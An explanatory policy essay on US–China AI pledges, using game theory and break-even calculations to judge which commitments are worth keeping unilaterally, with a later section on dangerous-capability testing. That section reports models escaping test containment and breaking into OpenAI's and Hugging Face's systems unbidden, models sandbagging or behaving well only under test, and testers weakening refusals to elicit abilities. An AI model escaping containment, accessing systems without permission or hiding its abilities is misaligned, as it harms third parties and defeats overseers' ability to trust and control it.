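# AI commitments that are worth keeping even if the rival defects

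## What the United States and China have promised each other on AI

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2024, their governments have promised each other that they will keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, hold talks on AI's risks, and open a line for warning each other about serious incidents. Such promises are pledges, meaning public or formal promises by a state or company about its own conduct, whether or not they are legally binding.

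When rivals exchange pledges, one side may defect, breaking its promise openly or in secret while the other keeps it. If the promise was to hold something back, the side that keeps it gives up the benefit and the other gains an advantage. States have often dealt with this risk through verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping its pledge. American and Soviet satellites, for example, could count missile silos. AI involves few objects that can be checked this way. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running ordinary software. A trained model is a set of files, which an engineer can copy and run elsewhere. A government can test a model, find that it gives expert help with a pathogen, and tell nobody. To detect such things, inspectors would need access to chips, code and staff, which both governments guard closely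 because the same access would help a spy.

A country that tests its own models for dangerous abilities learns something useful even if the other country never tests anything. A promise to run such tests could therefore be worth keeping whatever the rival does, and it would not have to wait for inspectors. The official record contains several promises that may be of this kind.

### From Geneva to Beijing

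American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the think tank Brookings described the meeting, which focused on military uses of AI, as a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Afterwards the US side called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both signalled that they wanted more talks.

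In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with that agreement. Formal talks then stopped. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while the technology was advancing so fast and causing so many incidents.

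President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 nominally ended the freeze. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. He gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. He said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to terrorist groups and other non-state actors, and he thought they could begin within four to eight weeks. China never confirmed that timetable, and the talks began about four months later.

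Meanwhile, Chinese scholars were publishing lists of topics the two countries might usefully discuss, and the newsletter collected several. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, thought a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wanted narrow topics where both sides plainly share the risk, such as technical exchanges on testing models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed exchanges on incident reporting and evaluation methods, provided they were mutual. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Neither scholar speaks for the government, but most of what officials took up that autumn was already on these lists.

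### The two texts of September 2026

On 4 September, Reuters reported that the United States and China were preparing their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues, so AI risk was discussed alongside tariffs.

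Bessent then told CNBC that both sides had agreed to a formal dialogue with an emergency line. He hoped to start work on protocols that would give the two governments a common view of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state actors, including those active in cyberspace. The Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞 reported his remarks in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September, Washington time. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Within hours, Xinhua published the Chinese account, a list of eight points, in English as *China and the United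 States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and in Chinese as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The seventh point is about AI.

| | US text | Chinese text, English version | Chinese text, original (translated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" | artificial intelligence |
| Status of the dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it | the two sides agree to establish it |
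| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | in November this year |
| Line for incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | a communication channel for AI incidents |

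The English versions are so close that officials must have worked from a shared draft. The most visible difference is the name for AI. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government's text does not use the new term in either language. The dates also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests the two governments counted the September talks as the first.

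In both versions, the two governments promised only to exchange views and set up a line. Neither promised to test or limit a model, or to send a warning when something goes wrong. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the line. Because each side promised so little, defection is hard to define. A government could break the September text by staying away from the talks or never connecting the line, and the other side would notice either failure without inspectors.

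In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), published by ABC News, the Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Some analysts it consulted still valued the working-level contacts. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw them as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which Xinhua's list mentions outside the eight points.

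### Shenzhen, and the session due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, to advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This went further than the September texts, though exchanging good practice still leaves each government free to do as it likes.

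The two governments were less friendly in the days before the meeting. The United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked on 16 November whether this would affect the summit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles around it, according to the China News Service reporter 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. On the same day, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

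Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use the technology (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The summit also ended with agreements on energy and nuclear risks that included the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

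It is less clear whether the promised session of the AI dialogue took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as pending on 17 November. In the remarks that Reuters reported on 20 November, Bessent credited the understanding on military decisions to the two presidents and mentioned no separate meeting of officials. The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised session. In September, Yonhap took the American text's phrase about the next exchange to refer to Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue has yet to become the working-level forum that its supporters hoped for. Officials may also have met without publicity. Either way, neither government is known to have announced testing standards, a definition of an incident or an opening date for the channel.

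Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to settle two trade issues there, reciprocal tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of the tariff truce. AI may come up, but Reuters did not list it among the issues to be settled.

### What the two leaders want

In public, the two presidents differ widely on AI regulation. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews's *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Chinese officials usually add that the United Nations should be central to any global system. Guo repeated this on 28 September while promising to keep talking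 to the Americans, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

Both the United States and China appear willing to cooperate on AI only within limits. Bessent believes that China is probably many years behind in AI chips. If he is anywhere near right, common rules that slowed the leader would suit China well, and Xi's appeals for cooperation are weak evidence that he would accept a limit that hurt China. Trump rejected global rules but still agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle about military decisions, all within three months. Bessent saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". For now, the two governments can probably agree only on promises that neither leader thinks will weaken his country's position in the AI race.

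### Five kinds of pledge, and a costlier one

Five kinds of pledge might fit that description. The two governments have gone further with some than with others.

- **Testing models for dangerous abilities.** A state would promise to check whether its most capable models can do specified harmful things, and to act on the results. So far Bessent has spoken only of comparing methods.
- **Keeping a crisis hotline.** Both governments agreed to one in September 2026.
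- **Reporting serious incidents.** This asks for more than a hotline, since a government would have to pass on bad news about its own country's models. The September texts provide the line and no duty to use it.
- **Refusing to help non-state actors build biological weapons.** Bessent has named non-state actors as a subject for the talks since May, but neither September text mentions them.
- **Keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions.** Biden and Xi agreed on this in 2024, and the Shenzhen understanding extends the idea to major military action in general.

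A cap on training compute is different because a state that kept to it could fall behind if its rival cheated. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make a model, and more of it has generally produced more capable models. Suppose both governments banned training runs above a certain size, and one secretly allowed a run ten times larger. The other would have given up a stronger model that it could have built, and would now face a rival that had one. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An official who believes that would find it hard to accept a cap without a way to check that China was complying.

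A cap would also be hard to check. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, which is why the Commerce Department's November measures covered overseas sites as well as chip sales. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to trace that computing power through third countries and then establish what the chips had been calculating. By contrast, if China never answered the incident line, the United States would lose little more than the cost of staffing its own end.

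## How to test whether a pledge pays when the rival breaks it

Most pledges fall between a hotline and a compute cap in how much they would hurt a state whose rival cheated. To judge a pledge, a government can assume that its rival is already cheating and compare what it would gain and lose by keeping its own word. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommended "AI safety in parallel", an approach that rests on this kind of reasoning. Each country reduces the risks from its own systems because it thinks its own security requires this, whatever the other country does.

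### Deriving the inequality

Suppose China has broken a pledge and the United States must decide whether to go on keeping it. Keeping it brings the United States some gain of its own, b, such as fewer accidents with American models. It also has a compliance cost, c, which is the money, time and capability that the United States gives up whatever China does. Finally there may be exposure, x, the further loss that the United States suffers because China exploits its compliance. Compared with breaking the pledge, keeping it changes the American position by b − c − x. Keeping it is therefore worthwhile when

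**b > c + x**

A pledge that meets this condition is worth keeping even if the rival breaks it. If the two sides of the inequality are equal, the state does as well by keeping the pledge as by breaking it, so it has no reason to break it.

Each of the three terms is a difference between keeping the pledge and breaking it. An accident with a Chinese model that would happen whether or not Washington kept its pledge belongs in none of them, even if it hurts Americans. Likewise, x covers only the harm from a stronger China that American compliance makes possible.

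The inequality also leaves out punishment. Many explanations of why rivals keep promises depend on it, because a state that cheats today expects others to retaliate later. In *Coordination and collaboration*, a study of why states set up international rules, Stein (1982) used "self-enforcing" more narrowly. Breaking the rule must harm the violator immediately, without anyone responding to the breach. A pledge worth keeping alone must be self-enforcing in this sense, because a rival that has already defected can no longer use the threat of defection to deter a breach.

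### Two worked cases

The figures in this table are illustrative and do not estimate the effects of any real pledge. All are for one year.

| | Testing before release | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Own gain (b) | $200m | $400m |
| Compliance cost (c) | $130m | $2bn |
| Exposure (x) | $20m | $3bn |
| Net result of keeping it alone | +$50m | −$4.6bn |

In the testing case, the United States promises that its developers will test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release and fix serious faults. Suppose a bad accident would cost the country $40 billion and testing lowers the chance of one by 0.5 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.005 × $40 billion, or $200 million. Testers and computing cost $30 million, and a two-week wait before release costs another $100 million in lost revenue. Losing some customers to a Chinese company that skipped the tests and released its model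 sooner costs $20 million more. The United States still gains $50 million.

The cap lowers the risk by one percentage point, so its benefit is twice as large. But American companies give up $2 billion by not building stronger models, and China uses its uncapped models to take markets and military advantages worth another $3 billion. If only the United States keeps the cap, it loses a net $4.6 billion.

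A lone cap has a modest benefit here partly because the rival carries on. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months when a common rule binds them all. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the reduction in risk disappears. Gan also considered the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. This is roughly what we would expect from the inequality, although companies may have other reasons for disliking speed limits.

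A cap that only one side keeps could even increase the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on rival countries, examines rules that slow the leading country while the follower races. Some of these rules lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the worldwide chance of one, because the follower caught up at the stage when the technology was most dangerous. That extra foreign risk belongs in x, and in those cases it was larger than the domestic gain. The result depends on Gan's assumptions about how danger grows with capability, which nobody can yet check.

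### Four games

The inequality covers only what to do about a rival that defects, so it leaves out the outcome in which both sides show restraint. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Russia would gain a considerable advantage if it built one and Britain did not. If both built, the advantages might cancel out and Britain would merely have wasted money. Restraint therefore failed the test, and the author favoured building. Jervis pointed out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

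Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. When two states make a pledge, each can keep it or break it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table ranks these outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in four well-known games.

| Game | Both keep | Only I keep | Only I break | Both break | Best reply if the rival breaks | Best reply if the rival keeps |
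|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | keep | keep |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | keep | break |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | break | break |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | break | keep |

A pledge passes the test if a party does better by keeping it alone than it would if both sides broke it. This is true in the games of harmony and chicken, but not in the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt.

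In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both do worse than if they had stayed silent. The illustrative compute cap has this structure if each side would also prefer to cheat while the other complies. In the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but a hunter who expects another to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too.

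In harmony, a state keeps the pledge whatever its rival does. The testing pledge would be harmony if faults in American models mainly hurt Americans. The United States would still like China to test too, so "only I break" ranks above "only I keep" in the table. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) defined harmony more strictly and required the opposite ranking. The difference doesn't affect the decision, because a state cannot choose what its rival does. Oye advised scholars who see states cooperating to suspect harmony before looking for cleverer explanations.

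In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both crash. A pledge can create a similar situation. Suppose the United States and China promise to share the cost of hunting down AI agents that have escaped control and are spreading across the internet. If neither pays, both suffer badly. If one pays, both are protected, so each would prefer that the other pay. The United States would keep this pledge if China broke it, but would be tempted to break it if China kept it.

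A pledge can therefore pass the test and still be unstable. Jervis observed that a player in chicken tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to give way. A government that announces it will keep its pledge whatever happens makes it easy for its rival to defect. Stein noted that two states in this position can settle on an arrangement in which one gives way, or both can accept their second choice. That compromise does not enforce itself, so each side needs some assurance that the other will stick to it. A pledge of this type that passes the test is unlikely to collapse completely, but one country may end up doing all the work.

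Scholars disagree about which game describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. The disagreement matters for diplomacy, because in a stag hunt two governments that trusted each other would both stop. It matters less for this test, because a state that stops alone does badly in either game.

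*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game scenarios for testing AI models, challenges the view that some safety pledges are worth keeping even if a rival breaks them. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which would mean that a country should drop them once its rival does. That is plausible for a practice that works only if everyone follows it, such as a shared standard for identifying AI agents online, but much less plausible for a test that stops an American model from helping someone attack an American city.

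Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, since other problems call for different institutions. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting subjects into games at all. He argued that states can always write a treaty on arms or trade in many ways, so they must first bargain over which version they want and then find a way to enforce it. His objection is a good reason not to give "testing" or "hotlines" a permanent label, since negotiators can write a testing pledge in dozens of ways, each with its own b, c and x.

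### What moves a pledge across the line

The illustrative testing pledge passes with a net gain of $50 million, which small changes to its text would erase. Each week of waiting before release costs $50 million, so if negotiators lengthened the wait from two weeks to three, the net gain would fall to zero even if exposure stayed the same. Exposure would probably rise too, because a Chinese competitor would have more time to win customers.

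Requiring tests for more models can have the same effect, because the danger is concentrated in the most capable models while the cost of testing rises with the number of models. Suppose extending the tests to hundreds of smaller models costs another $100 million and lowers the risk by another 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $20 million. The pledge would then lose $30 million a year.

Negotiators might also expand a testing pledge to include an exchange of methods. This adds risk, because a method for detecting a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would accept a little of that risk. He thinks that if a technique made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. He would closely watch the balance between safety and capability gains, and would keep to broader approaches to testing where direct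 technical exchanges looked too risky.

The cost of a duty to act on test results comes later and all at once. Suppose testers find that a finished model has a dangerous ability, and the pledge requires the developer to withhold it for several months. The delay costs the United States $3 billion in lost business and lost ground to China. If releasing the model would add 10 percentage points to the chance of the $40 billion accident, withholding it avoids $4 billion in expected losses, and the pledge still pays. If the added risk is only 5 points, withholding it avoids $2 billion, and the government has a reason to break its word. A pledge that looked worthwhile at signing may therefore stop being worthwhile once a test finds a danger. Removing the duty would not solve this, because tests prevent few accidents if nobody acts on the results.

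The size of the leader's lead matters most for pledges that slow development. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives this dilemma more strongly than anything else. He argued that states that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what others do before responding. A country with a two-year lead in AI is in this position, since a two-week testing delay would hardly affect its lead. The same delay would use up most of a three-week lead.

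Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how the lead affects a much bigger decision, whether to pause the development of superintelligence while the rival races. They assumed that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. C is the cost of such a catastrophe, measured in units of what a safe victory would be worth. The leader should pause alone if

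C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

Here s is the 85 percent chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. B measures the boost from racing and equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. P is the leader's chance of losing if both countries make the same choice, so it falls as the lead grows.

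With the model's values of W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two evenly matched countries each have P = 0.5. Pausing alone would then make sense only if a catastrophe were at least nearly 9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, P drops to about 0.12 and the threshold falls to about 1.4. The follower's threshold rises to more than 16, because a country that is behind has less to lose by gambling. The scale has no real-world unit, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size. They suggest that keeping the same pledge alone could be worthwhile for the United States but not for China.

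*Agreements Have a Clock*, part of Gan's work on rival countries, estimates that a follower starting six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. It needs more than six because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The time also shrinks during a pause, since both countries keep adding chips. If both stop and the follower secretly restarts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months, although the gap in capability has not changed. The six-month gap is an assumption of the scenario, not a measurement of China's actual position. Even so, the model shows how the same pledge could pass the test in its first year and fail it in its third.

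Negotiators can also restructure a pledge that fails this test so that it is worth keeping even if the rival defects. Jervis noted that states often divide one large deal into a series of small ones, so that each side loses little if the other cheats and can stop before the next round. A three-month limit that both sides must renew exposes each to less risk than a five-year one, provided that each can find out what the other did during those three months.

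### When nobody can measure b, c and x

One could object that these terms are guesswork. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a 0.5-point reduction in risk, and estimates of exposure depend on what China would do with an advantage it does not yet have. Governments have disagreed about such things even when the technology was familiar. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides made very different estimates of x. Opponents thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

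Some people also leave accidents out of the calculation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone always loses security by this measure. But the formula has no term for accidents, so b is zero by construction, and any safety measure that slows development will fail the test. An official who thinks this way will reject pledges that a colleague worried about accidents would accept.

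Companies weigh the pledge differently because they pay most of the compliance cost, while the public gets most of the benefit. If American developers expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage from an accident, testing would be worth $20 million to the industry but cost it $150 million. The industry would rather not test, even though testing would benefit the country. A government that signs such a pledge must therefore be able to make its companies comply.

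A break-even calculation gets around part of this problem, because officials who cannot agree on x may still agree on whether it is above or below some figure. The break-even point is x = b − c, which for the testing pledge is $200 million − $130 million = $70 million. Exposure would have to exceed three and a half times the original estimate before the United States did better by breaking its word. An official who opposes the pledge can then be asked to explain how China would gain that much from a two-week delay. Such a gain might be plausible if the American lead were only three weeks.

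For the compute cap, the benefit minus the cost (b − c) is −$1.6 billion, so the cap would fail the test even if the exposure (x) were zero. How China might exploit the cap matters to the result only if someone first shows that the benefit is larger or the cost smaller.

The same method can show where a favourable verdict is weak. The testing pledge breaks even when b is $150 million, which corresponds to a risk reduction of 0.375 percentage points instead of 0.5. Someone who thinks that tests miss many dangers needs to lower the estimate by only a quarter to reach that point. The case for this pledge therefore depends more on how well the tests work than on anything China does.

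The cap would need a benefit of $5 billion. If an accident would cost $40 billion, the cap would have to lower its probability by 12.5 percentage points, which seems far too much to expect from one country acting alone. If the cap lowered the probability by only one point, the accident would have to cost $500 billion. People who fear human extinction would put the cost much higher, which is how Roussel and colleagues conclude that a pause can be in a country's own interest. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly found that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Much of the disagreement over caps is about how bad the worst accident would be and whether a country that slows down alone makes it less likely.

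A government may abandon a pledge after its rival does, even if it accepts the calculation that keeping it is better. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a game in which each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback. The 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory work after their planned hypotheses had failed, and volunteers in a game are a poor proxy for a cabinet. But if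 officials react similarly, news that China had stopped testing could lead Washington to stop too, even if its own figures favoured continuing.

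## Testing models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results

The illustrative testing pledge had a net benefit of $50 million, provided that tests catch enough dangers and delay developers by only two weeks. Better evidence on both points has emerged since the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, found signs that an unreleased model called Astra could break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. The company paused part of its training, paid for closer monitoring and started to rewrite its own safety rules. A national testing pledge would require developers to respond in a similar way whenever a test went badly, so OpenAI's experience helps show what the pledge would cost.

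### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do specified harmful things, and it starts with the choice of a threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the threats the company tracks most closely. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something nobody could have caused at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or irreparable. Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

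Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they build a harmless substitute. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, they might copy a company's network onto isolated machines, leave flaws in the software and tell the model to fetch a particular file. This is easy to score, because the model either gets the file or doesn't. Biological tests are harder to design, since a good written answer about laboratory work is weak evidence that a novice could do the work.

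The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Models normally refuse to help with attacks, so testers weaken the refusals. They also connect the model to suitable tools and let it try many times. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100, yet a tester who tried once would probably conclude that it could not do the task. Even if a model fails 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

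Testers compare the results with thresholds that the company set beforehand. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. Its rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

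The last step is deciding how to act on the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. After two more weeks of tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

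### What testing costs

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself cause an accident. While OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down, the models got around the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta has disclosed a similar incident. Testing therefore needs good containment, and a country that tests carelessly could lose some of the safety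 it hoped to gain.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires new monitoring software whenever it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The software checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing bill. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

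An overhead of that size could make the illustrative pledge lose money, since its testers and their computing cost only $30 million a year. If the monitored work used $1 billion of computing, monitoring would add $200 million and turn the $50 million gain into a $150 million loss. The pledge would then break even only if monitoring cut the chance of the $40 billion accident by another 0.375 percentage points. That seems achievable for a system that watches models while they work, but it puts much more money at risk than the tests alone.

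The delay from testing can be short, because a developer does not have to finish all its analysis before each release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a full Risk Report every three to six months and asks any outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. A significantly more capable model gets a separate risk analysis when it is released.

Developers publish much less about staff, and outsiders have trouble telling whether a team even exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

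### Why a state gains from testing its own models

American companies, hospitals and government offices are the heaviest users of American models, so they are the first to suffer when one misbehaves. Hugging Face, for example, is based in New York. A Chinese promise to test models would not have protected it, and OpenAI's tests would have been just as useful even if China had broken that promise.

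Some benefits of testing grow if the rival cheats. When a test shows that a model can find unknown flaws in software, its developer can give the model first to the people who maintain that software. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders of computer systems can get ahead of attackers. If a Chinese company is about to release an equally capable model without testing it, American defenders need that head start more. Tests of a country's own best models also show its government what other countries' models will probably be able to do some months later.

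China has an additional reason to test because many of its best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. An American company that finds a fault in a model it runs on its own servers can correct it or shut off access, but a Chinese company cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied, so it needs to find serious dangers before release. Chinese users would be among those at risk from any it missed.

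A pledge that covers only testing carries little risk if the rival defects. The rival gains a few days in the market and perhaps learns from published results that some ability is within reach. Governments can limit what the rival learns by keeping the most sensitive results secret, though they would then have less to show each other.

### What the tests can miss

A model that recognises a test can mislead its testers. It may deliberately underperform to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to draw out the hidden ability or, if that fails, to assume that the model has the highest ability consistent with the evidence. A model may also behave well during the test and badly afterwards. That is harder to guard against, because the equivalent cautious assumption would be that the model will do any harm it can. Anthropic expects that models may become better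 at detecting and manipulating tests, and it recommends that developers of the most capable models consider whether those models have tampered with the safety evidence.

The science is also young. Anthropic's early rules included some exact numbers, such as how much computing to use on elicitation and how large a safety margin to leave between a model's measured ability and the danger threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced them with general requirements, because it did not think anyone could yet say with confidence what the margin should be. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test more often but less well. In 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research twice within four months. A pledge between governments that set numbers like these would probably become outdated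 just as quickly.

These weaknesses make testing less useful regardless of what China does, and they could easily eliminate the illustrative pledge's small gain. They could even make testing harmful if officials took a clean result as proof of safety and relaxed other precautions.

One danger in exchanging test methods with China is that a test of hacking ability can also be used to train it. A developer can put a model into the simulated network, reward it each time it gets the file, and repeat this many thousands of times. Elicitation methods carry a similar risk because they get better performance out of a model. Lessons about containment look much safer to share. If a Chinese laboratory learned how OpenAI's models got out of their test environment, it could better secure its own, and Americans would be safer as well. The two governments would only have to wait until the affected companies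 had fixed the flaws.

### When a result means holding back a model

Acting on a bad test result can disrupt a developer's work far more than running the test. Constantin reported that in August OpenAI paused its pre-release reinforcement learning for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also announced that its rules, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

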